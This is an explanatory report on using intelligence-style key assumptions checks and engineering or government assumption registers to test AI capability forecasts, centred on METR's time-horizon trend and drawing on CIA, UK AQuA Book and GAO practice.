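# Key assumptions checks and assumption registers for AI capability projections

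## Evidence, assumptions and overconfidence in a forecast

Forecasts of AI capability rest partly on measurements and partly on premises that nobody has established. Two tools from other fields deal with the premises. A key assumptions check, which intelligence services teach to their analysts, is a procedure for writing down the premises of a judgment, challenging each one and revising the judgment accordingly. An assumption register, familiar in engineering, public modelling and finance, is a maintained table that lists each premise with its basis, owner, rating, effect on the result and review date. Anyone who wants to use these tools on AI needs to settle how they apply to capability forecasts, and whether they make forecasters less overconfident or only make their reports longer.

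### One forecast taken apart

"AI systems will complete month-long software tasks by mid-2030" is a shortened version of a result in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), a paper from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. This one sentence combines measured data with two assumptions, and its conclusion depends on all three.

The data came from 170 software and research tasks, which take a skilled person anything from a second to 30 hours. Kwa and colleagues had professionals attempt most of the tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. They then ran 12 leading models released between 2019 and 2025 on the same tasks, about eight times per task, and fitted a curve for each model:

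probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h and β are estimated by the fit, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and zero into one half. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success. So h is the model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, in this case 50%. GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the horizons against release date gives a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

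"Complete" therefore means something weaker than a reader might suppose. Horizons are four to six times shorter at 80% success than at 50%. A 50% horizon also does not mean an even chance on every task of that length. METR's page of running results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that GPT-5, whose horizon is about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded at a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

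Even the data depend on assumptions. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that a time horizon is a statistical estimate, not a direct measurement of a physical quantity. METR had no usable human times for 29% of the 228 tasks in its later suite, so it used an expert's estimate. Nguyen and Fithian also dropped the assumption that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so a model's horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. They do not challenge the exponential growth itself.

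Projecting a date from such data requires assuming that the trend continues. Going from 110 minutes to a working month of 167 hours is an increase by a factor of about 91, or six and a half doublings. At 207 days each, these take 3.7 years, which from April 2025 leads to the end of 2028. Kwa and colleagues put their central estimate at mid-2029 because o3 lay above the long-run line from which they extrapolated. Tests of existing models cannot establish that the next six doublings will take as long as the last six. Kwa and colleagues note that training models to act as agents and automating AI research would probably speed up the trend, while constraints on computing power could slow it down.

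The forecaster also has to decide which past period the future will resemble. With the enlarged task suite, METR (2026) calculated in January a doubling time of 196.5 days over the whole period and 130.8 days since 2023. Both figures are correct for their periods, but at the faster pace the same six and a half doublings take 2.3 years and end in August 2027. The shape of the curve is also uncertain. METR prefers an exponential to an S-shaped curve because growth has shown no sign of slowing, and because the early part of an S looks exponential, so small differences in the data would imply wildly different ceilings. These are good reasons not to fit an S-shaped curve, but they do not rule out a ceiling.

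The other large assumption is that the test represents real work. METR calls its tasks "cleaner" than most paid labour because they are self-contained and a program can score the answers. Kwa and colleagues rated the tasks for "messiness", meaning features of real work such as scarce resources or a changing environment. They found that models did worse on messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy ones. They also had two groups make repairs to METR's own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The models' results matched the contractors' times, so a "month" of work means a month for somebody new to the job.

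New evidence on this assumption has appeared in late 2026, and much of it is unfavourable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest evaluations, which include longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities kept growing exponentially, but that METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful and that the models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's own benchmark index, met the group's standard for its employees.

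The writer Naam (2026) makes a much stronger claim in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finding that benchmark-based horizons at 80% success are 33 and 41 times longer than figures from inside OpenAI and Google. Part of that ratio may come from the method, since Naam converts scores on Epoch's index into horizons instead of using horizons that METR measured. But suppose a factor of 33 is right and also applies at 50% success. If the gap stays constant, the horizon for real work needs five more doublings to catch up, which delays the forecast date by a little under three years at the 2025 pace. If the gap widens over time, as Naam argues it does, the horizon for real work grows more slowly than the benchmark trend, and the date extrapolated from that trend is a poor guide to when real work will reach the same level. Whether the gap grows therefore matters more to the forecast than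 its current size.

The remaining part of the forecast is the judgment. Kwa and colleagues gave an 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030 for the first AI with a one-month horizon (their introduction gives mid-2031 as the late end), provided that the trend continues and the results carry over to real tasks. The sentence at the start of this analysis omits these conditions, the success rate and the interval.

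### Assumptions, projections and conditional forecasts

An assumption is a statement that a forecaster treats as true without having established it. Many assumptions are reasonable, and every forecast needs some. A projection, such as the interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030, is a statement about the future based on observed data and assumptions about what will continue or change.

A conditional forecast applies only if a named assumption is true. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, makes one when it extends METR's trend to a workday, a workweek, a workmonth and a workyear, and calls the resulting dates an extrapolation "if the fitted trend continues". Its uncertainty bands come from resampling the models 10,000 times, and the paper notes that they reflect variation among the selected models but not uncertainty in METR's sample of tasks. If the trend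 breaks next year, the forecast will no longer apply, but it will not have been wrong. Someone who repeats the dates without the condition makes a stronger claim, and should say how likely they think the condition is.

Assumptions are easily confused with scenarios, measurement errors and value judgments. A scenario describes a possible course of events for people to think through. Its writer need not believe it, but a forecaster who relies on an assumption has to treat it as true. A measurement error is a gap between a recorded value and the true one. Better data would shrink that gap, but timing past tasks more accurately cannot settle an assumption that a trend will continue. A value judgment is a claim about what is good or worth doing, such as that governments ought to prepare for month-long AI work, and no test result could refute it.

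In practice, measurement errors and assumptions can be hard to separate. METR's analysis treats each task's human time as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in those times through to the results. The intervals around the horizons widened by 14%, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variant, so this measurement error has little effect on the trend. However, ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger people had attempted the harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time. Until someone obtains the data to test this, the absence of such a bias remains an assumption.

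### Overconfidence and how to score it

Overconfidence means being more certain of judgments than their accuracy warrants. A forecaster's probabilities can be too extreme, as when only 70% of the events they call 90% likely happen. Their ranges can also be too narrow, as when their 80% ranges contain the true value only half of the time.

On 14 January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted the longest 50% time horizon that METR would have measured by the end of the year. The old trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra allowed for a faster recent pace and chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged the forecast much too conservative because METR had estimated a new model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66.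 *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report in The Information, put the level by November at about a human work week, roughly Cotra's 80th percentile. This result alone is hardly evidence of overconfidence, because a range from the 20th to the 80th percentile should miss two times in five. The "again" in Cotra's title is stronger evidence, because repeated errors in the same direction suggest that a premise needs changing.

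Calibration is the match between a forecaster's stated probabilities and how often the events happen, so it cannot be judged from a single forecast. If a forecaster is well calibrated, events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time, and about 80% of the forecaster's 80% ranges contain the true value.

The usual way to put a number on probability forecasts is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the probabilities and the outcomes, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not:

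Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

A lower Brier score is better. A 90% forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. The penalty is 81 times larger when the event does not happen, so a forecaster who says 90% needs to be right nearly that often to score well.

| Probability stated each time | Events that happen | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 of 10 | 0.09 |
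| 90% | 7 of 10 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 7 of 10 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 7 of 10 | 0.25 |

A forecaster who gives each of ten events a 90% chance, and sees seven of them happen, gets a Brier score of 0.25, the same as someone who says 50% every time. Lower scores are better, and saying 70% each time would have reduced the score to 0.21. The difference of 0.04 is due to overconfidence and equals the square of the gap between 0.9 and 0.7. The remaining 0.21 is due to the forecaster's failure to distinguish the seven events that happened from the three that didn't, so calibration is only part of forecasting skill.

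Nguyen and Fithian use scores of this kind to compare statistical models of the METR data, scoring each model on tasks held out from the fitting. A good score shows that a curve predicts success well on more tasks of the same sort, but it cannot show whether those tasks resemble a software engineer's usual work.

The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011), a review of behavioural science for the American intelligence agencies, attributes overconfidence partly to problems with little structure, people's tendency to overestimate in hindsight what they knew, and forecasts vague enough that forecasters can claim success afterwards. It puts most weight on feedback. Meteorologists, expert bridge players and professional horse-race handicappers are well calibrated, and all of them get plenty of prompt, clear feedback. A forecaster who says in 2025 what AI will do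 by 2030 gets one result, perhaps five years later, and may then have to argue about what a word such as "complete" meant in the forecast.

### What an unlisted assumption does to a range

An unlisted assumption could make a forecast overconfident. A statistical model's range covers uncertainty inside the model, such as which tasks were sampled or how much the runs varied, but not the chance that the model's premises are false. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge in the caption to their chart of extrapolated dates that it leaves out future changes in the trend and doubts about external validity (whether the results hold outside the test), which account for most of their uncertainty. Their 80% interval therefore reflects only the smaller part of that uncertainty.

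The effect on a probability follows from elementary rules. Let E be the event that month-long AI arrives by mid-2030 and A the claim that both conditions hold. Then

P(E) = P(E | A) × P(A) + P(E | not A) × P(not A)

If the 80% interval leaves 10% on either side, P(E | A) is 0.9. Suppose, for illustration, that A has a probability of 0.7 and that E has a probability of 0.4 if A fails. Then P(E) is (0.7 × 0.9) + (0.3 × 0.4) = 0.75. A forecaster who gives 90% as the probability of E is treating A as certain without saying so.

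Listing assumptions does not always make a forecast more cautious, because the trend can also fail by speeding up. With 0.95 in place of 0.4, P(E) is about 0.92, slightly above the original figure, and the range should extend towards earlier dates. The trend does seem to be speeding up. Faisal gives the current doubling time as about 3.6 months. Going from a work week to a work month takes two doublings, so at that pace METR's tests would show a one-month horizon during 2027, before the 80% interval begins. Kwa and colleagues mentioned this possibility and calculated that the 2024–2025 trend alone would put much of the probability in 2027, but readers can easily quote the interval without this caveat.

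Listing assumptions might help forecasters avoid overconfidence. Once a forecaster has written down "the trend continues" as a separate assumption, they can ask how probable it is and what would follow if it were false, and widen the forecast's range accordingly. The National Research Council recommends a version of this for intelligence work, called sensitivity analysis, in which analysts change an assumption (for example, economic growth of 7% instead of 3%) and record how much the result changes. Psychology also offers some support for the idea, since people are good at finding reasons for the explanation they already favour but can produce contrary reasons if required to.

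This reasoning is plausible, but a key assumptions check could still fail. Forecasters can list only the premises that occur to them, and they may overlook the damaging one because it is so familiar. They may also write down an assumption, agree that it is shaky and still leave the 90% in their forecast unchanged. A neat table of assumptions might even reassure them. The National Research Council's committee heard from advocates of structured analytic techniques, the family of step-by-step methods that includes the key assumptions check, and responded that every such method needs to be evaluated under conditions as close as possible to those in which analysts work.

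## How a key assumptions check is carried out

The key assumptions check grew out of a CIA effort in the 1990s to fix badly argued papers. In 1993 Douglas MacEachin took charge of the Directorate of Intelligence, the agency's analytic branch, and spent weekends reading papers it had already published. *Improving Intelligence Analysis at CIA*, Davis's introduction to Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), reports that MacEachin thought roughly a third of the papers written to help policymakers had no discernible argument behind their judgments, and another third had a flawed one.

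### From linchpin analysis to Directive 203

Robert Gates, who ran the directorate from 1982 to 1986, had already tried to raise its standards by reviewing almost every paper before publication and sending back the poorly supported ones. Analysts took more care over their evidence, but they had no guidelines for meeting Gates's standard and wasted much effort guessing how to meet it. MacEachin gave them a method called "linchpin analysis". The analyst names the "drivers", the factors that will decide the outcome, and then states the "linchpins", the argument's assumptions about those drivers.

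An intelligence failure in 1973 illustrates a linchpin assumption. On 6 October, the CIA told Secretary of State Henry Kissinger that war between Israel and Egypt and Syria was unlikely, hours after he had learned from other sources that it had begun. Jack Davis, a veteran CIA analyst and teacher, examined the case in an essay reprinted by Bruce (2016) in *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis*. The analysts knew that both Arab armies were mobilising, but took this for training or defence because they assumed that Egypt would not attack until it had rebuilt its air force, which would take several years. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, planned to hold off Israeli aircraft with Soviet missiles instead. If the analysts had written down their assumption, a reader could at least have asked whether Egypt had another way to counter those aircraft.

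MacEachin set up workshops on the method and a course, "Tradecraft 2000", which nearly all the directorate's analysts and managers took in 1996 and 1997. Early in 1999 Davis found that many analysts were using variations on the linchpin idea, but he still came across poorly supported papers.

In October 2002 a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment by the American intelligence agencies, judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme around the time UN inspectors left in December 1998. In fact Saddam Hussein had ordered the destruction of Iraq's stockpiles of banned weapons in 1991 and had stopped developing new ones. RAND's *Assessing the Tradecraft of Intelligence Analysis* (Treverton and Gabbard, 2008) quotes the presidential commission that investigated the failure, which found that analysts were "too wedded to their assumptions about Saddam's intentions". A review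 group whose report the CIA published found that the analysis relied heavily on information from before late 1998 and on long-held, untested assumptions. The agencies had also contributed to the failure by collecting too little intelligence and trusting poor sources.

The CIA responded in May 2004 by taking all its analysts off their normal work for half a day to review their methods. *Continuous Learning in the DI* (2004), the CIA booklet from those sessions, calls for rigorous testing of assumptions and warns against keeping a line of reasoning merely because it has worked before. Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act later that year. Mark Lowenthal, a senior intelligence official at the time of the estimate, told AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence, that the attacks of 11 September 2001 provided the emotional impetus for reform,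 but that most of the legislation was a response to the Iraq mistake. The act created a Director of National Intelligence, whose office (ODNI) had to make someone responsible for ensuring that finished analyses follow proper methods. ODNI issued common standards in 2007.

Those standards are now in Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). Under the directive, analysts should distinguish between the underlying information, their assumptions and their judgments. It defines assumptions as "suppositions used to frame or support an argument" and judgments as conclusions based on information, analysis and assumptions. In METR's forecast, the measured time horizons are information, the continuation of the trend is an assumption, and the date for month-long AI work is a judgment.

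Under the current directive, analysts should state an assumption explicitly when it is the "linchpin" of an argument (the word is MacEachin's) or when it bridges an important gap in the information. They should explain how the judgment would be affected if the assumption were wrong and, where appropriate, name indicators that would change the judgment. But the directive is a standard for finished papers and does not prescribe a key assumptions check, so an analyst could satisfy much of it by adding a paragraph to a completed draft.

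### The four steps

The procedure itself is in the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009), a manual of structured analytic techniques. It has four steps:

1. Write down the current judgment where everyone involved can see it.
2. List every premise, stated or unstated, that has to be true for the judgment to be valid.
3. Challenge each premise: why must it be true, and does it hold under all conditions?
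4. Cut the list down to the premises that must be true, and consider what information would show that they are not.

Writing the judgment down matters because people in the same meeting often hold different versions of it. For example, "AI will soon do a month's work" and "an AI system will succeed at half of METR's month-long tasks by mid-2030" require different assumptions, and a group that hasn't agreed which one it is checking will end up arguing about different claims.

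Listing the unstated premises is harder. One way is to take each piece of evidence for the judgment and ask what else must be true for it to support that judgment. For METR's forecast, this reveals the two large assumptions already described, that the trend continues and that the test tasks resemble real work.

For the challenge, the Primer supplies questions, which in substance are these:

- How confident are we that the assumption is correct, and what explains that confidence?
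- What circumstances or information might undermine it?
- Is it really a key uncertainty that we have been treating as a fact?
- Could it have been true in the past but be less true now?
- If it is wrong, would the judgment change significantly?

Analysts also ask whether an assumption that was true in the past is still true. That question would have been awkward in 2002, when most of the information on Iraq's weapons was about four years old. It is also awkward for AI forecasters, because METR's doubling time since 2023 is about two months shorter than its figure for the whole period. Anyone who still assumes the longer doubling time has to explain why.

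An analyst can build on an assumption without giving it a probability. Once the analyst decides that an item is an uncertainty, they have to either estimate how likely it is or present the judgment as a conditional forecast.

### Bringing in outsiders

Richards Heuer and Randolph Pherson, who wrote a textbook of structured techniques for intelligence analysis, describe the key assumptions check as a group exercise. IrregularChat Wiki's *Key Assumptions Check* summarises the steps from a 2015 casebook by Beebe and Pherson. An organiser gathers a group that includes outsiders. The group lists its assumptions on a whiteboard, criticises them, sorts them into three categories and revises the list. *Notes on Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis* (2021) reproduces a passage in which Heuer and Pherson say that other fields are now adapting the check.

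The group rates each assumption as supported, supported with caveats, or unsupported. The casebook labels the middle category "uncertain", but "supported with caveats" is more useful because somebody then has to write down the caveat. For example, ErnestScribbler's robustness check supports the assumption that METR's human task times are accurate enough to show the trend, with the caveat that stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks. If an assumption is unsupported, the group has to decide whether to look for evidence, make the forecast conditional on the assumption, or stop relying on it.

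The check includes outsiders because colleagues who have worked on a subject together tend to share premises. PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, describes a similar method for discussing value-laden assumptions with scientists and stakeholders, and warns that its results may depend on the number of participants, their backgrounds and the facilitator's choices of procedure. Two groups could therefore check the same forecast and produce different lists of assumptions. An organiser with the resources might run two groups and compare their lists.

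An outsider also has to be willing to keep disagreeing with the experts. In 1973 the chairman of the committee responsible for warning American intelligence agencies of coming dangers was worried about a war in the Middle East. He called in the CIA's specialists in two successive weeks to tell them so, but he deferred to them both times because they had followed the region for years and he had only recently begun to read about it closely. He was right to worry, but the warning report never included his concerns.

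### The Washington sniper

The Primer's worked example comes from October 2002, when a series of sniper attacks killed ten people in and around Washington. The initial working assumption was that the killer was a lone white man with military training who drove a white van. The Primer splits this profile into five assumptions and assesses each.

| Assumption | Assessment in the Primer | What proved true |
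|---|---|---|
| The sniper is male | Highly likely, but not certain | Correct |
| The sniper is acting alone | Highly likely, but not certain | Wrong: there were two people |
| The sniper is white | Likely, but with some risk in ruling out others | Wrong: both were Black |
| The sniper has military training | Possible, but not enough to exclude untrained suspects | Correct for John Allen Muhammad, an army veteran, but not for Lee Boyd Malvo, his 17-year-old accomplice |
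| The sniper is driving a white van | A credible witness, but more than 70,000 white vans registered in the suburbs | Wrong: the car was a blue Chevrolet Caprice |

Splitting the profile into separate assumptions shows how uncertain it was as a whole. If each "highly likely" assumption had a 90% chance of being right, the "likely" one 70% and the other two 50% each, and all five were independent, the chance that the entire profile was right would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 14%. These numbers are only for illustration, but investigators who find each assumption reasonable can easily feel much surer of the full profile than that.

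The assessments give a sense of the risk in acting on each assumption. Looking only for men would rarely have misled the police, whereas ruling out everyone who was not white could have made them dismiss the actual killers. The van was a poor guide because even a correct sighting would have left tens of thousands of vehicles to search. However, the ratings do not show which assumptions were wrong, since "acting alone", which was wrong, got the same rating as "male", which was right.

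The CIA constructed this example after the arrests, knowing which parts of the profile had failed, so it illustrates the method but does not test it. Investigators who ran a check during the attacks might have listed other assumptions, or put more trust in the witness who saw the van. Davis's essay describes the bias in such cases: critics who know the outcome overestimate how well they would have done themselves.

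### Where the procedure breaks down

A group can challenge only the premises that at least one member notices. Davis describes a "paradox of expertise", in which the more people know about how a country normally behaves, the harder they find it to believe signs of something exceptional. A senior analyst who had misjudged the end of communist rule in Eastern Europe in 1989 recalled that experts with deeper knowledge took longer to see what was happening in the streets. Because expertise usually serves analysts well, its premises can go unexamined for years.

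The way an organisation divides up its work can also hide a premise. Lowenthal thought the worst flaw in the Iraq estimate was that analysts saw the country as a set of weapons programmes and lost sight of it as a place. A check on the missile programme alone would probably have produced premises about missiles but none about what Saddam's government was trying to achieve. Forecasters who study only benchmark scores could similarly leave out the finances of AI companies.

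Sometimes the question itself contains an assumption. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008), a companion to the CIA's manual, gives the example of asking whether Taiwan's government will collapse when China launches rockets at the island. This question assumes that China will attack. Similarly, "How fast will AI improve once it does most AI research?" assumes that AI will come to do most AI research. A group should rewrite such questions before it begins the check.

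The opposite failure is a list full of things that nobody doubts. Cutting it to premises that "must be true" does not fully solve this. Month-long AI work by mid-2030 certainly requires the electricity grid to keep running, but no one needs a meeting to establish that. A premise deserves the group's time if it might plausibly be false and if the judgment depends heavily on it. Rearranging the earlier formula for P(E), with A now standing for any assumption behind the forecast, shows why both conditions matter:

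P(E | A) − P(E) = P(not A) × [P(E | A) − P(E | not A)]

The left-hand side is the error a forecaster makes by treating A as certain. In the METR illustration, where A had a 30% chance of failing, the error was 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. If the grid has one chance in a thousand of failing, the error cannot be larger than 0.001, however badly a failure would hurt AI. Both assumptions are load-bearing, meaning their failure would substantially change the conclusion, but only the one in the METR illustration is worth discussing.

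AI tools can quickly produce long lists of assumptions. *Key Assumptions Check*, an online note on the technique, describes an experiment in which Scott Roberts had GPT-4 extract the assumptions from a finished report on North Korean IT workers. The model found about 30, of varying quality, and often missed evidence for them elsewhere in the report, which it had read in separate pieces. A newer model that reads the whole report at once should make fewer of these mistakes. Someone still has to decide which three or four of the 30 could overturn the conclusion if they were wrong.

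If an assumption is worded vaguely, no evidence can show that it is false. The supervisor of the CIA's Arab-Israeli military analysts later said that, as signs of war appeared in 1973, his team decided not to panic until they saw a certain development. When it came, they decided to wait for another, and then for a third, by which time the fighting had started. Because they kept changing the test, nothing short of war could count against their assumption. "AI progress will continue" is just as hard to disprove, since some benchmark will always be rising. A more specific assumption, such as "METR's 50% time horizon will double at least every eight months until the end of 2028", could turn out to be false, so a group can argue about it and later find out who was right.

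Ratings also need careful wording. In the sniper example, military training is rated "possible", which could mean 5% or 60%. Directive 203 defines "likely" as 55–80% and "very likely" as 80–95%, and a group could use that scale for its assumptions.

Finally, the check may come too late. The Primer recommends it above all at the start of a project, although analysts can also use it before they finalise a judgment or when a group has worked on an issue long enough to become set in its views. In The Cipher Brief, a former practitioner advises challenging assumptions "explicitly, early, and often". By the time a draft is complete, analysts have usually defended its conclusion to colleagues and managers, some of whom have their own positions to protect. If the check then finds a weak premise, adding a caveat is much easier than changing the forecast. Groups can watch for this by recording their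 probability before and after each check. If the probability never changes over dozens of checks, the group is probably holding them too late or only for show.

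## What assumption registers record in engineering, public modelling and finance

An assumption register records which premises a group doubted in its key assumptions check, what evidence the group had for the others, and whether anyone has reviewed them since. It preserves this information for as long as people use the forecast. Without a register, someone who picks up the forecast a year later may not know any of this.

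Each entry needs an identifier, so that other documents can cite the assumption without paraphrasing it, and exact wording, so that everyone who disputes it is disputing the same claim. It also gives the evidence or argument for the assumption, rates the quality of that support, and names an owner responsible for noticing when the assumption stops being true. The assumption's effect on the result needs its own column, because a conclusion can depend entirely on a fairly well-supported assumption and barely at all on a pure guess.

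The entry also needs a date and a version. For example, METR's estimate of the long-run doubling time changed when METR enlarged its task set. If a forecaster overwrites the old figure, readers can no longer tell which figure each published forecast date depended on.

### The West Coast rail franchise and the AQuA Book

In October 2012 the British government cancelled a competition to run trains on the West Coast Main Line, weeks after announcing a winner. The transport secretary, Patrick McLoughlin, said officials had made mistakes over inflation and passenger numbers when working out how much money bidders had to guarantee. *Financial modelling in government* (2022), by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, confirms that errors in models contributed to the incorrect information bidders received.

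The Treasury responded with a review of the models used across government, led by Sir Nicholas Macpherson, then its most senior official. The review made eight recommendations in 2013, and a working group set up afterwards wrote the Aqua Book, a 2015 guide to producing reliable analysis. The franchise failure is a better argument for checking models than for keeping registers. A log could have recorded how the model was meant to treat inflation, but somebody would still have had to compare the log with the calculations.

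The latest edition of the Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025) defines an assumptions log as a register of assumptions that have a risk assessment and a sign-off from an appropriate group or stakeholder. The log should describe each assumption, quantify its effect and reliability, and record when and why it was made, who made it, and who signed it off. In the book, "should" means that analysts either comply or explain why they haven't. The book reserves "shall" for rules without exceptions, such as the rule that the analyst and the "assurer", who checks the analysis, must be different people.

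The book also recommends that analysts state whether their data and assumptions have a limited lifespan or depend on particular conditions. Data can have a "sunset date", after which somebody has to refresh or review them. Forecasters could easily give assumptions sunset dates too, so that someone has to decide whether to keep each entry when it expires. Otherwise an entry can stay in the register for years because nobody has a reason to review it.

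Best Practice and Impact's *Assumptions and decision log guide*, a draft for analysts in the British government, provides a more detailed template with 17 fields for each assumption. The analyst gives the assumption an ID, describes it in plain English, explains its basis, links to supporting work and, where possible, adds a number and a range. For example, an analyst who assumes that the counts in a dataset are accurate to within five units would enter ±5.

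Another field lists the other assumptions that each assumption depends on. The National Audit Office found such links at the Department for Work and Pensions, which uses separate models to forecast how many jobcentre staff it needs for Jobseeker's Allowance and Universal Credit. Both models depend on how fast claimants move from the first benefit to the second. If only one team changed that rate, the department could count the same claimants twice or miss them. The department avoids this by having groups of analysts, policy staff and operational experts agree on shared assumptions.

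The template has fields for internal and external reviewers and for the dates of the last and next reviews, but none for an owner. This is a serious gap because a reviewer can approve an assumption and have no responsibility for it afterwards, and a review date is easy to miss when nobody is assigned to it. The template also has no version field, but Best Practice and Impact recommend storing the log with the project's code in Git, which automatically keeps every earlier version of a file.

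Its ratings are coarse. Analysts rate quality as red, amber or green, and sensitivity as low, medium or high. These labels help readers find the worrying entries in a long list, but "high" sensitivity could mean that a forecast moves by six months or by ten years. Quantifying the effect, as the AQuA Book recommends, is more demanding but more useful.

### Ground rules and assumptions in American cost estimates

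The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, covers assumptions in the fifth of the twelve steps in its *Cost Estimating and Assessment Guide*. GAO defines them as judgments "postulated as true in the absence of positive proof", which is close to this report's definition. It distinguishes them from ground rules, which are fixed conditions given to the estimator. Estimators need assumptions only where no ground rule applies.

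The distinction is useful for AI forecasts. If a client asks when an AI system will reach a one-month time horizon at 50% success, the 50% is a ground rule, and the forecaster doesn't have to defend it. The forecaster's expectation that the trend will continue is an assumption. A ground rule can still be unrealistic, however. GAO's *Assumptions, Sensitivity, and Risk Analysis* advises estimators to always work out what would happen if the official schedule slipped, especially when they know it is ambitious.

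GAO wants assumptions to be measurable and specific. "Transaction volumes will grow greatly" is too vague, but an estimator can model an average of 500,000 transactions a month, growing at 5% a year, and then change the numbers. GAO also recommends keeping all the assumptions in one place to make this kind of sensitivity analysis quick.

GAO's *Survey of Step 5*, a checklist for this part of the guide, adds that estimators should document the historical data behind each assumption, consult technical staff, and trace each risk to the piece of work it would affect. Managers should see the list of assumptions because rejecting even one could invalidate large parts of an estimate. The record also allows someone to reconstruct the estimate after the people who made it have left, as GAO's *Identify Ground Rules and Assumptions* mentions.

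The three sets of guidance compare as follows.

| Field | AQuA Book | Best Practice and Impact template | GAO guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | None specified | Unique ID, with IDs of related assumptions | None specified, but risks traced to pieces of work |
| Wording | Description | Plain English, with a value and range if possible | Measurable and specific |
| Basis | Why the analyst made the assumption | Reasons and links to evidence | Source, rationale and historical data |
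| People | Who made it and who signed it off | Internal and external reviewers | Estimators, with advice from technical staff |
| Quality | Reliability, in numbers | Red, amber or green | Known weaknesses and risks |
| Effect on result | In numbers | Low, medium or high | Sensitivity and uncertainty analysis |
| Dates | When the analyst made it | Last and next review | None specified |

None of the three has a field for an owner responsible for keeping the entry accurate. The AQuA Book comes closest because it records who made the assumption.

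Reviewers can object more precisely to a specific assumption than to a vague one such as "construction will become more efficient". For example, the US Navy estimated that it could design and build 12 Columbia class submarines for $115 billion, and that the first would take 12 million hours of direct labour. After adjusting for weight, this was 17% fewer hours than the first Virginia class submarine had needed. At the Virginia's rate, the new boat would have taken about 14.5 million hours. GAO found that the efficiencies behind the Navy's lower number were either unsubstantiated or without precedent in shipbuilding records. The Congressional Budget Office expected a saving of 8% across the class, while the Navy expected 19%.

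But the same programme also had a gap that a reviewer could have missed even after checking every entry on its list of critical systems. In its 2015 assessment of the submarine's technology, the Navy did not identify several systems as critical, including the nuclear reactor and the integrated power system. Congress therefore may not have had a full picture of the technical risks.

GAO says the likely effects of not identifying ground rules and assumptions include inaccurate budgets and managers who misunderstand their own estimates. These expectations are sensible given GAO's long experience as an auditor, but its checklist does not compare the accuracy of programmes that did and didn't record their assumptions. Some agencies have not required such records. According to GAO's *Assessing the Thoroughness of an Organization's Estimating Guidance*, the Department of Energy's 2010 project management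 order required only one of the twelve estimating steps, an independent cost estimate for large projects, and did not require anyone to identify ground rules and assumptions.

### Whether departments keep their logs

Seven years after the first Aqua Book, the National Audit Office examined how British government departments managed their models. Departments listed 962 models as business-critical, meaning that an error could do serious financial, legal or reputational damage, or that important decisions depended on them. The auditors closely studied 12 models in four departments. They expected each model to have a single log of its data and assumptions, including their sources and quality, but found that these logs were "sometimes missing". They did not say how many were missing, and 12 models are too few to estimate a rate for all 962.

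In other logs, the auditors found assumptions without supporting evidence and a backlog of routine updates. The Department for Work and Pensions forecasts its workload from assumptions about which administrative tasks its staff must do and how long each one takes, but the basis for these assumptions was not always clear. The pandemic then disrupted the department's plans to collect new evidence. In some teams, only one analyst was fully trained to run the model, so if that analyst had resigned, the team could have lost most of the knowledge that the log was supposed to preserve.

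Officials in several departments told the auditors that the people who commission models do not always treat quality assurance as a priority, and sometimes allow too little time and money for it. Keeping a register takes time away from the next piece of work, and the benefits mostly go to other people later. *Aqua Book resources* (2015), the government's collection of templates, describes using the templates as good practice but optional.

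The effect column often contained little as well. Most of the models produced a best estimate, which was tested for sensitivity to a small group of assumptions. The Department for Education tested only some of its main assumptions about student loans, largely because the models took so long to run. By contrast, its apprenticeships forecast had a range meant to reflect uncertainty in all its assumptions. The National Audit Office reports the AQuA Book's argument that decision-makers who receive only a best estimate implicitly treat the combined uncertainty as negligible.

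A register also can't catch mistakes in a model's calculations, however well it records the assumptions. In one department's accounts for 2020–21, the auditors found calculation errors of £800 million and £45 million in two forecasting models. Colleagues within the modelling teams had reviewed the calculations, but nobody independent had.

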